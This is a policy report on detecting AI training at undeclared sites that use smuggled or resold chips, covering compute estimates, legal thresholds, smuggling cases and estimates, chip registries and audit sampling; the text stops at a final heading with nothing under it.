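# Detecting AI training at unregistered sites that use informally acquired chips

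## The scenario, and what a detector has to find

Developers train AI models on AI chips, specialised processors that do very large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The largest models need thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months. The chips are convenient to regulate because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and an inspector can count them. Many proposals for policing AI development therefore start from a list of known chips in known buildings.

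The scenario starts outside that list. An actor buys AI chips through an *informal channel*, which is any route outside the maker's tracked sales, whether lawful resale or smuggling. The actor installs them in a building, tells no authority, and trains a model there. The building is an *unregistered site*, a place running AI chips that nobody has declared to the authority that requires declaration. A *registered site* is a data centre that its operator has declared to that authority and opened to its checks.

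The evidence a government can get depends on whether the site is inside its borders. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor training through the chips, distinguishes a government overseeing companies in its own country from states checking on each other. A domestic government can order an electricity company to hand over its records, while a foreign government has to ask for them or spy. Much of the technical literature addresses the foreign case, but a smuggler who rents a warehouse falls under the domestic one unless the local government is complicit.

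### From purchase to finished model

The actor has to get through six stages, and at each of them other people may end up holding a piece of evidence. ("Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

| Stage | What the actor does | Trace | Who may hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquire | Buys chips through an informal channel | Payments, customs entries, serial numbers | Sellers, banks, customs offices |
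| Install | Moves servers and cooling equipment into a building | Deliveries, building work, new outdoor equipment | Contractors, neighbours, satellite operators |
| Power and cool | Draws electricity and gets rid of the heat | Meter readings, warm exhaust | Electricity companies, satellite operators |
| Train | Runs the chips together for weeks or months | Steady demand day and night; activity logs, if the chips keep any | Electricity companies, staff |
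| Move data and weights | Brings in training data, takes out the model | Volume and timing of network traffic | Internet carriers |
| Use | Runs the model or passes it on | An online service, outputs, copies | Customers, carriers, victims |

None of these records shows a training run by itself. A customs office has an entry for some boxes, and an electricity company has a customer with an unusually even load. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe most of the physical and financial traces in the table and argue for combining methods so that one covers the weak points of another. Someone would have to compare the customs entry with the meter reading, but customs officials and electricity companies ordinarily have no reason to talk to each other.

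Detection also has a deadline, which is the end of the training run. Shavit points out that once a run has finished, people can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards. A detector who finds the building a month too late recovers the chips but perhaps not the model. Warning from the first three stages is therefore more useful than warning from the last two, even where the later evidence reveals more about what the actor was doing.

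### Diverted chips, unregistered sites and forbidden runs

Three claims about such a site are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that someone diverted the chips, that the operator failed to register the site, and that the training run broke a rule. Any one of them can be true while the other two are false. *Diversion* here means moving chips from a declared buyer or destination to an undeclared one.

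Suppose customs officers establish that 2,000 chips left a distributor for a declared buyer and never arrived. That proves diversion, but not training at an unregistered site. The chips may still be in their crates, or a later buyer may have installed them in a registered data centre. They may also be used for inference, which means answering requests with a model that has already been trained, in this case by somebody else.

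An unregistered site need not involve smuggling. By 2023, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that year that governments might be unable to locate some of the older ones. A firm that bought such chips lawfully but then ignored a new duty to declare them would be running an unregistered site.

A forbidden run can also take place in a registered data centre, on chips with complete paperwork, so Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training as separate violations. They say that even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need activity logs from the chips to recognise an unauthorised run. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

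Lawmakers can close some of this gap with a legal presumption. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That would help against an operator who refuses to let inspectors in, but it would also count against one who is hiding something else, such as tax fraud or a trade secret. What the operator is hiding also matters for the response, since Wasil and colleagues argue that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a weaker one than an illegal training run.

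### How large a run a given site can manage

Regulators measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability.

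The size of a run then follows from four numbers:

**training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training software achieves. The rest is lost while the chips wait for data, memory or other chips. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform 2,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6), or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

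The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption, though a reasonable one. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines under the EU's AI Act include a hardware-based method for estimating compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example in which 370,000 hours of H100 time yield 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies 49% utilisation. At that rate, the totals below would be nearly a quarter higher.

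This report uses three example sites as reference points from here on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt each. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000. The table applies the same price per chip to the larger sites, ignoring bulk discounts and smugglers' mark-ups.

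| Site | Running time | Training compute at 40% utilisation | Power draw | Cost of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s | 1 year | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 16 kW | $0.5 million |
| 2,000 H100s | 100 days | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 MW | $60 million |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 days | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 MW | $3 billion |

The smallest site has two servers with eight chips each. The scenario becomes serious at the middle site, where 2,000 H100s could do as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, in about 44 days. Scher and colleagues put that training run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Algorithms also improve, so the same site can train more capable models each year without new chips.

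A detector can use the formula in reverse to estimate compute from power use. A building that steadily draws 2 megawatts could be running about 2,000 H100-equivalents, and the date the load began limits how much computing they could have done so far. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates are feasible but coarse, good enough for large violations but doubtful for small ones. An upper limit on compute also doesn't show whether the chips were training anything.

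### Which rules such a run would break

Two laws in force use training compute as a trigger, and both apply to models. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers may estimate their compute from hardware records, within a 30% margin of error. The Commission considers a model "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or certain other media. These rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Amendments to the Act a few days earlier did not defer them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments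 Enter Into Force*.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. A secretive buyer with 100,000 chips and no revenue would therefore be exempt from most of those duties.

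The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit both AI training and the hardware used for it. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require reporting and approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of location, chip type, quantity and serial numbers within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they worked together, which matters because developers can spread a run over several sites.

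The time each site would need to reach each line, again at 40% utilisation, shows how differently the rules bear on them:

| Threshold | 16 H100s | 2,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22: approval needed (proposed) | 18 days | 3.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23: ban on further training of older models (proposed) | 6 months | 35 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24: ban on new training (proposed) | 5 years | 15 days | 7 hours |
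| 10^25: EU AI Act (law) | 50 years | 5 months | 3 days |
| 10^26: California SB 53 (law) | 500 years | 4 years | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit so that an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware would be infeasibly slow. The limit works for a new model, since 16 chips, or two servers, would need five years to reach the prohibited amount of training. It works less well when someone starts from a public model, because the same chips would reach the threshold for prohibited further training in only six months. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but this assumes that the chips run at full speed, and 18 days is more realistic.

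The small site is also exactly at the hardware threshold. The draft treaty requires registration only above 16, so its operator would not have to register but could still break the training rules. Whether the middle site crosses the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how long it trains. Its 100-day run falls short, but another six or seven weeks would take it over, and an inspector could not tell from a chip count which had happened.

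Other proposals set different thresholds. Those that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten list two more recent proposals that would ban training only above 10^27. Those two would also require licences for hardware, one from 10^17 FLOP per second (roughly 100 H100s) and the other from 10^18 (roughly 1,000). The middle site would need a licence under both, and the small site under neither.

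Neither the AI Act's compute thresholds nor SB 53 requires anyone to register a building. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, summarises the Californian duties as published safety frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting. Other laws on energy reporting, building permits and export licences can oblige an operator to disclose something about a data centre, but they differ from country to country. A breach of one of those duties would show that the operator had hidden a building, but not what the chips inside were doing.

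### Which methods can reach a building nobody declared

Wasil and colleagues sort ten detection methods by whose cooperation they need.

- **National technical means** need no permission from the suspected state. They comprise remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods** need that state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers.
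- **Hardware-dependent methods** need chip makers to build something into the chip, either location tracking or automatic reporting of forbidden uses.

The second and third groups are less effective at an unregistered site. Inspectors need an address, and routine inspections go to declared data centres. Inspectors can also make a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a place suspected of undeclared activity, but the suspicion has to come from another source. A mechanism inside the chip would go with it into any building, declared or not, but Wasil and colleagues concede that advanced chips already in circulation were built without one.

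So most of the initial finding falls to national technical means, some of which need more outside help than the name suggests. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, power monitoring depends on the electricity company's cooperation, and aerial photography depends on access to airspace. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as a way to get the grid data. A government searching its own territory faces much lower obstacles, but the three groups say less about what is feasible in that case.

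Finding hidden sites is also what existing proposals cover least. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and sorted their policies into three jobs: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, preventing new chips from slipping away, and finding capacity that is already hidden. The proposals focused mostly on monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, because a small facility resembles many ordinary buildings. Baker and colleagues include the absence of hidden data centres among the things a treaty partner must verify, but they limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes the 16-chip site.

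More hopeful assessments tend to concern sites whose locations are known. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe relies on special verification hardware inside the data centres, which can be installed only at known sites.

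All of this is a forecast. No treaty of this kind exists, so there is no record of inspectors catching or missing violators. The nearest evidence comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note, and people who evade those restrictions actually carry out the first stage of the scenario. Their cases can show which traces exposed a buyer. They are mainly evidence of diversion, though, because an export offence depends on where the goods went, and a prosecutor can prove it without learning what the chips computed. The cases also cover only evaders who were caught, so they are a poor guide to how many people evade the controls undetected.

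## How chips reach undeclared owners, and how many do

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and smugglers and resellers have met part of that demand. Almost all the evidence on how many chips move through informal channels comes from this trade.

### Four ways to buy

Some buyers break no law. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* points out that dealers can legally sell advanced chips to countries not under an export ban. Companies that replace their servers can also sell the old ones second-hand. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through server makers and other partners, so it may not know where they are after a resale or two. TechRadar's example is Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller that in October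 2026 advertised 80 servers containing 640 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips, supposedly in Malaysia awaiting delivery to Russia. Selling them within Malaysia would have been legal at that point, but delivering them to Russia would not. The research firm WireScreen, which found the advertisements, could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped a restricted chip.

A front company hides the real buyer from the seller. Prosecutors in Florida allege that two men set up a fake property firm in Tampa and used it to send 400 Nvidia A100s, an older model, to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026).

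Sending goods through countries like these is called transshipment. The exporter declares a permitted destination, and someone there sends the goods on. Two customs offices then each hold only part of the record of the journey.

The remaining route is a sale inside the destination country. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the AI data research group Epoch AI. Brokers there advertise openly, and newspaper reporters counted between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Public institutions also buy chips this way. C4ADS, a research group that uses public records to investigate illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million,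 often from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

One chip can take several of these routes in turn, passing from a front company to a warehouse abroad and then to a broker in Shenzhen. Anyone who adds up the chip counts reported at each stage will count some chips twice.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A customer who rents computing power over the internet never handles a chip. The chips may sit in a declared data centre, with serial numbers that match the paperwork, while the user's identity stays hidden. An inspector trying to identify the user would find the useful evidence in the data centre's customer records, and customs entries or electricity bills would add little.

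Chinese companies have rented computing capacity abroad to use chips they could not import, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, then began requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres.

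A customer could stay below that threshold by renting just under 750 H100s and still perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for new training, in about 39 days at 40% utilisation. But under the rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Exporters must also treat a failure to supply enough information as a red flag, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

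### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents having reached undeclared owners, though most of these are allegations not yet proved in court. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 to an alleged scheme involving servers from the US maker Super Micro and about 111,000 to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The other cases make up about a tenth of the total. If Megaspeed's denials are true, the total would fall by about 40%.

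Epoch AI infers the rest of the estimate, which covers undetected smuggling, in two ways. In one, it takes the documented diversions, discounts them for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and divides the result by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that investigators and reporters have found.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers chip smuggling closer to financial fraud than to drug smuggling. It also assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals.

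Most of the range in this method's estimate comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of the trade that investigators found. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts. The total would be about 190,000 if investigators found 80% of the trade, 600,000 if they found 25%, and 1.5 million if they found 10%. Epoch AI's full model gives a similar spread for this method, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000.

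The other method starts from the sellers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 of them, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up to account for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A lot of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, where the high figure is nearly 60 times the low one.

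Epoch AI combines the methods by drawing random values from both and averaging them, with more weight on the diversion method. It acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the range. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either method. A higher bound is reasonable if the two methods go wrong for different reasons, which seems mostly true, although both rely on press investigations. A cautious reader might still prefer the wider ranges from the separate methods.

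Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that roughly 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS work, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent estimates would provide.

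### Nvidia's much smaller figure

Nvidia has long played down chip smuggling. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath in December 2026 that some chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman who spoke after a closed session with Huang (The Korea Times, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026).

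An unconfirmed figure attributed to Nvidia puts the diversion in recent court cases below half of one percent of an unspecified total. Epoch AI's numbers can be used to check whether this is plausible. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's AI computing power, the world has about 22 million, and half of one percent of that would be 110,000.

| What to count | H100-equivalents | Share of 22 million |
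| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro servers that the indictment explicitly places in China | about 29,000 | 0.1% |
| All servers in the Super Micro indictment | 141,000 | 0.6% |
| All public allegations | 282,000 | 1.3% |
| Epoch AI's median, including undetected smuggling | 660,000 | 3% |

The first row assumes that the $510 million of servers traced to China had the same mix of chips as the full $2.5 billion. The smaller US cases would add only a few thousand chips. A share below 0.5% is therefore plausible for chips firmly traced to China in court papers, but slightly too low for everything prosecutors allege. Dividing by Nvidia chips alone would raise all the percentages, because the world total includes other makers' chips.

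The two figures conflict only if Nvidia's is read as an estimate of all smuggling. Epoch AI's lower bound alone is 1.3% of the world total. Court cases also leave out investigations that have not reached court. US Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November 2026 that there were dozens, if not hundreds, of investigations into possible export crimes, according to Minval Politika's *Генпрокурор США вступился за Nvidia на фоне расследований*.

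### Three cases

Operation Gatekeeper led to a guilty plea from Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who admitted using his company to order more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the server maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in several countries, and he gave Lenovo false names for the final users. The Wire China found no indication in the court papers that Lenovo took part.

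The first batch reached a buyer in Shenzhen with little trouble. Export-control agents stopped a later shipment in February 2025, and prosecutors say the group then moved chips through warehouses near New York, where workers relabelled them. In May the agents received a tip about a warehouse in New Jersey, sent in an undercover officer and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips and paid a $1 million ransom, not knowing that it went to the government. When The Wire China described the case in early 2026, two other defendants had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial.

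Enforcement only partly worked in this case. Epoch AI reads the plea deal as showing that 1,776 chips, about a quarter of the order, reached China.

C4ADS (2026) used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. No court finding is involved. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s. If they contained only H100s at the price used for the example sites, they would hold about 430 chips in total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it could count only chips that the records explicitly mention.

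Megaspeed is a much larger case, but its outcome is less certain. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's checks at its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit.

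On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled US goods, and the department will normally refuse. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is also on the list, calls that listing an error, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing is not a conviction. A criminal investigation was still open in December, but such investigations can end without charges, as The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* notes.

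The listing may also have less effect than it appears to. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, argues that the listing omits the provision needed to cover many chips made outside the United States, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026).

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The US blacklisted the company 17 months after Nvidia's listing. These delays matter for a detector because the two larger example sites finish their training runs in 100 days.

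### Whether enforcement makes a difference

Prices suggest that enforcement is reducing the supply of smuggled chips. In April 2026 Reuters reported that a server with eight B300 chips cost about $1 million in China, nearly double the earlier price. OODA Loop's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* summarises the report, in which industry sources said that a crackdown on smuggling was drying up black-market supply. They also cited strong demand from Chinese technology companies, so enforcement does not explain the whole increase. The high price also means that some servers are still reaching buyers.

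Seizures give more direct evidence. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one network smuggled 74 Nvidia servers to China and then tried to divert another 56, which the coast guard seized in May 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. On those figures, more than half the servers got through. Nine people, including an Nvidia manager, face charges. Nvidia says it found no sign that he knew of the alleged scheme.

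The United States has since acted to restrict transshipment itself. From 19 November 2026, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, with an exception for certain US-related companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, which has largely closed one of the legal informal channels there. For example, a dealer with servers in a Malaysian warehouse can no longer lawfully sell them to another company in Malaysia without US permission.

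Smugglers still have routes that the five-country requirement doesn't cover. It includes Malaysia but not Vietnam or India, the other two transit countries that C4ADS identified. It also would not have applied to Hsu's purchases, because he bought the chips inside the United States. The requirement is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

Smuggling could fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register moved exports of H200s and less advanced chips from a policy of denial to case-by-case review. If Chinese companies can import those chips legally, they have less reason to pay a smuggler.

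### Which of the example sites informal supply could fill

The smallest site, with 16 H100s, needs so few chips that almost any reseller could supply it. One server with eight Nvidia B300s would be enough if each B300 equals about 2.2 H100s, the average for the chips in Epoch AI's Megaspeed entry, which are mostly B200s. The server would then total roughly 18 H100-equivalents, which also exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16 for undeclared hardware. It would cost $1 million at Chinese grey-market prices, compared with an estimated $500,000 for 16 H100s at ordinary prices.

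The middle site needs 2,000 H100s, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Informal sellers have handled orders of this size. In 2024, a vendor in China told the New York Times about a single order of 2,000 chips, and the smuggling group in Operation Gatekeeper delivered nearly that many before agents broke it up. At the April 2026 price, the same computing power in B300 servers would cost about $110 million, compared with $60 million for H100s bought normally. The higher cost would deter some buyers, but not a well-funded company or a state.

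Orders this large attract attention. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. An actor who bought in small lots to avoid inspection would need many more orders. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found over three years would fill only about a fifth of the middle site.

These comparisons come from China, where brokers can sell restricted chips openly. A buyer in a country that policed resale would find fewer sellers. Chips smuggled into China may be known to the Chinese government, so Epoch AI's total measures evasion of US controls, not the number of chips at unregistered sites.

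The largest site needs 100,000 H100s, about 15% of Epoch AI's median estimate and a third of its lower bound. Enough chips for such a site may have entered China, but they went to many buyers. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply clusters of that size. Only the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations involve that much computing power. US authorities have investigated both, and neither case shows that the chips ended up in one building.

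## Serial numbers and chip registries

US export controls depend on officials being able to check who ends up with a chip and notice when it moves through a third country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability. A *chip registry*, which records the owner and location of each identified chip and is updated at every transfer, could provide part of both.

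### What the numbers identify

The label on a shipping box is the easiest identifier to read and to replace, and it shows only what the sender claims is inside. In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels on the chips with the name of a fake company, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

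The serial number on a server, or on a circuit board inside it, can be traced to records the manufacturer keeps for repairs and warranty claims. But it identifies the equipment that holds the chips, not the chips themselves. For example, an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 AI chips, has its own serial number, which stays with the rack if someone removes the chips. A registry therefore has to record which chips are in which board, server and rack, and technicians have to report every swap.

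The chip can also hold an identifier that software reads from the running chip. Reading it takes longer than scanning a sticker because the inspector needs electricity and access to the machine. The software can also report a false identifier. A stronger version uses a secret key stored in the chip. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the registry checks the signature against a key recorded at manufacture. The random number changes each time, so an old answer can't be reused.

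This works only while the key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the key the main security issue for chips that report their own position, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. An extracted key would also let someone fake the chip's identity.

### A chip's life in a registry

Shavit's monitoring scheme needs a chip registry because inspectors would examine a random sample of each owner's chips, which works only if they know how many chips the owner has. An owner who bought 10,000 chips and declared 8,000 could pass every inspection of those 8,000 while training a forbidden model on the other 2,000. Shavit therefore wants the countries that produce chips to account for each one along the supply chain.

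The record begins at manufacture, when the maker enters the chip's identifier, model and first buyer. A government or treaty body has only a few factories to watch. For chips that have already left the factory, Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with owners' reports and confirming them with visits.

At each transfer, the seller reports the sale and the buyer confirms it. Both reports matter because a seller has little reason to care what happens to a chip after payment. If the chip stays registered to the seller until the buyer confirms, the seller remains responsible for it.

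The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues allows 90 days between register updates, which is long compared with a training run. The middle example site, with 2,000 H100s, would reach the treaty's limit for new training in 15 days.

During an audit, inspectors choose registry entries at random and check in person whether the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version in which inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that no one removes any. They say this could start immediately, without new hardware, but the inspectors would need access to the buildings.

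The last entry for a chip records its retirement, either because it failed or because its owner scrapped it. The registry needs evidence that the chip was destroyed, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrapped. A failed chip can't respond to a software query, so the inspector has to rely on its physical markings again.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that hidden buildings may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow. Several data centres can also work together on one training run, so a search might have to find many small buildings instead of one large one. They still recommend monitoring both chips and data centres.

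### What a registry misses

A registry entry shows where a chip was last honestly declared to be, and the chip may have moved since. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies installed the chips in data centres abroad, where they passed an inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The report relied on unnamed sources and remains unconfirmed. If it is right, a registry entry made on the day of the inspection would have been accurate but soon useless for locating the chips.

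Chips sold before the registry opened are a larger problem. Shavit notes that many lack the security features his scheme needs, and that governments may be unable to add those features later. In his view, these chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that a monitoring system can reliably detect.

That bound could be high. A census that found 99.9% of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents would still miss 22,000, enough for eleven middle sites. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones get faster, although better algorithms let older chips do more.

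A registry also omits chips from makers that refuse to take part. If it covered Nvidia but not the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, an actor could fill a building with Huawei chips and the records would show no chips missing. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, so cooperation from a few companies may not cover most of the market for long.

Even a complete registry can show that a chip is missing without showing where it went. Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed left open where about 50,000 chips went. The registry does name the last declared owner, whom a domestic government can question.

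### How many chips an auditor has to check

Suppose that a share *f* of an owner's declared chips is gone and an auditor checks *n* chips at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so:

**chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1% of an owner's chips are missing, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of selecting at least one missing chip. The chance is almost the same whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million, because 300 is a small part of either total.

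The formula assumes that the auditor notices every missing chip, but an owner who expects an audit may have replaced missing chips with substitutes. If each check has a chance *d* of exposing a substitute, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *d* × *f*)^*n*. When a check exposes only one substitute in ten, the same 300 checks find a problem about 26% of the time. To get back to 95%, the auditor would need about 3,000 of these checks, or 300 that expose every substitute.

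The table applies this to an owner with 100,000 declared chips.

| Chips replaced by substitutes | Share of stock | Checks for a 95% chance, if every check exposes a substitute | Checks for a 95% chance, if one in ten does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.016% | about 17,000 | impossible in one round |
| 2,000 | 2% | 149 | about 1,500 |
| 20,000 | 20% | 14 | 149 |

An auditor could detect the loss of enough chips for the middle site in a few days' work if they all came from this owner. To detect the loss of the 16 chips needed for the smallest site, the auditor would have to check about a sixth of the stock, even with perfect checks. With weak checks, checking all 100,000 chips once would give only an 81% chance of detecting the loss.

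Chips usually come in servers of eight. If an owner has removed whole servers, an auditor learns little more from reading all eight chips in a server than from reading one. Opening 38 servers would give the auditor just over 300 chip readings but only 38 independent checks. With 1% of the servers missing, the chance of finding a gap would be about 32%, rather than the 95% that 300 independent checks would give.

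Honest owners' records contain mistakes. Suppose 0.5% of chips are absent for innocent reasons, such as repairs or typing errors. An auditor who checked 300 chips and treated any mismatch as a violation would have a *false-alarm rate* (the share of innocent cases that a test flags) of 78%.

The auditor could wait for five mismatches before acting, which would cut the false-alarm rate to about 2%. But if an owner had also diverted 1% of the chips, the auditor would have only a 47% chance of finding five mismatches. The auditor can do better by asking the owner to account for each mismatch, since a repair shop can confirm that it has a chip.

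### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

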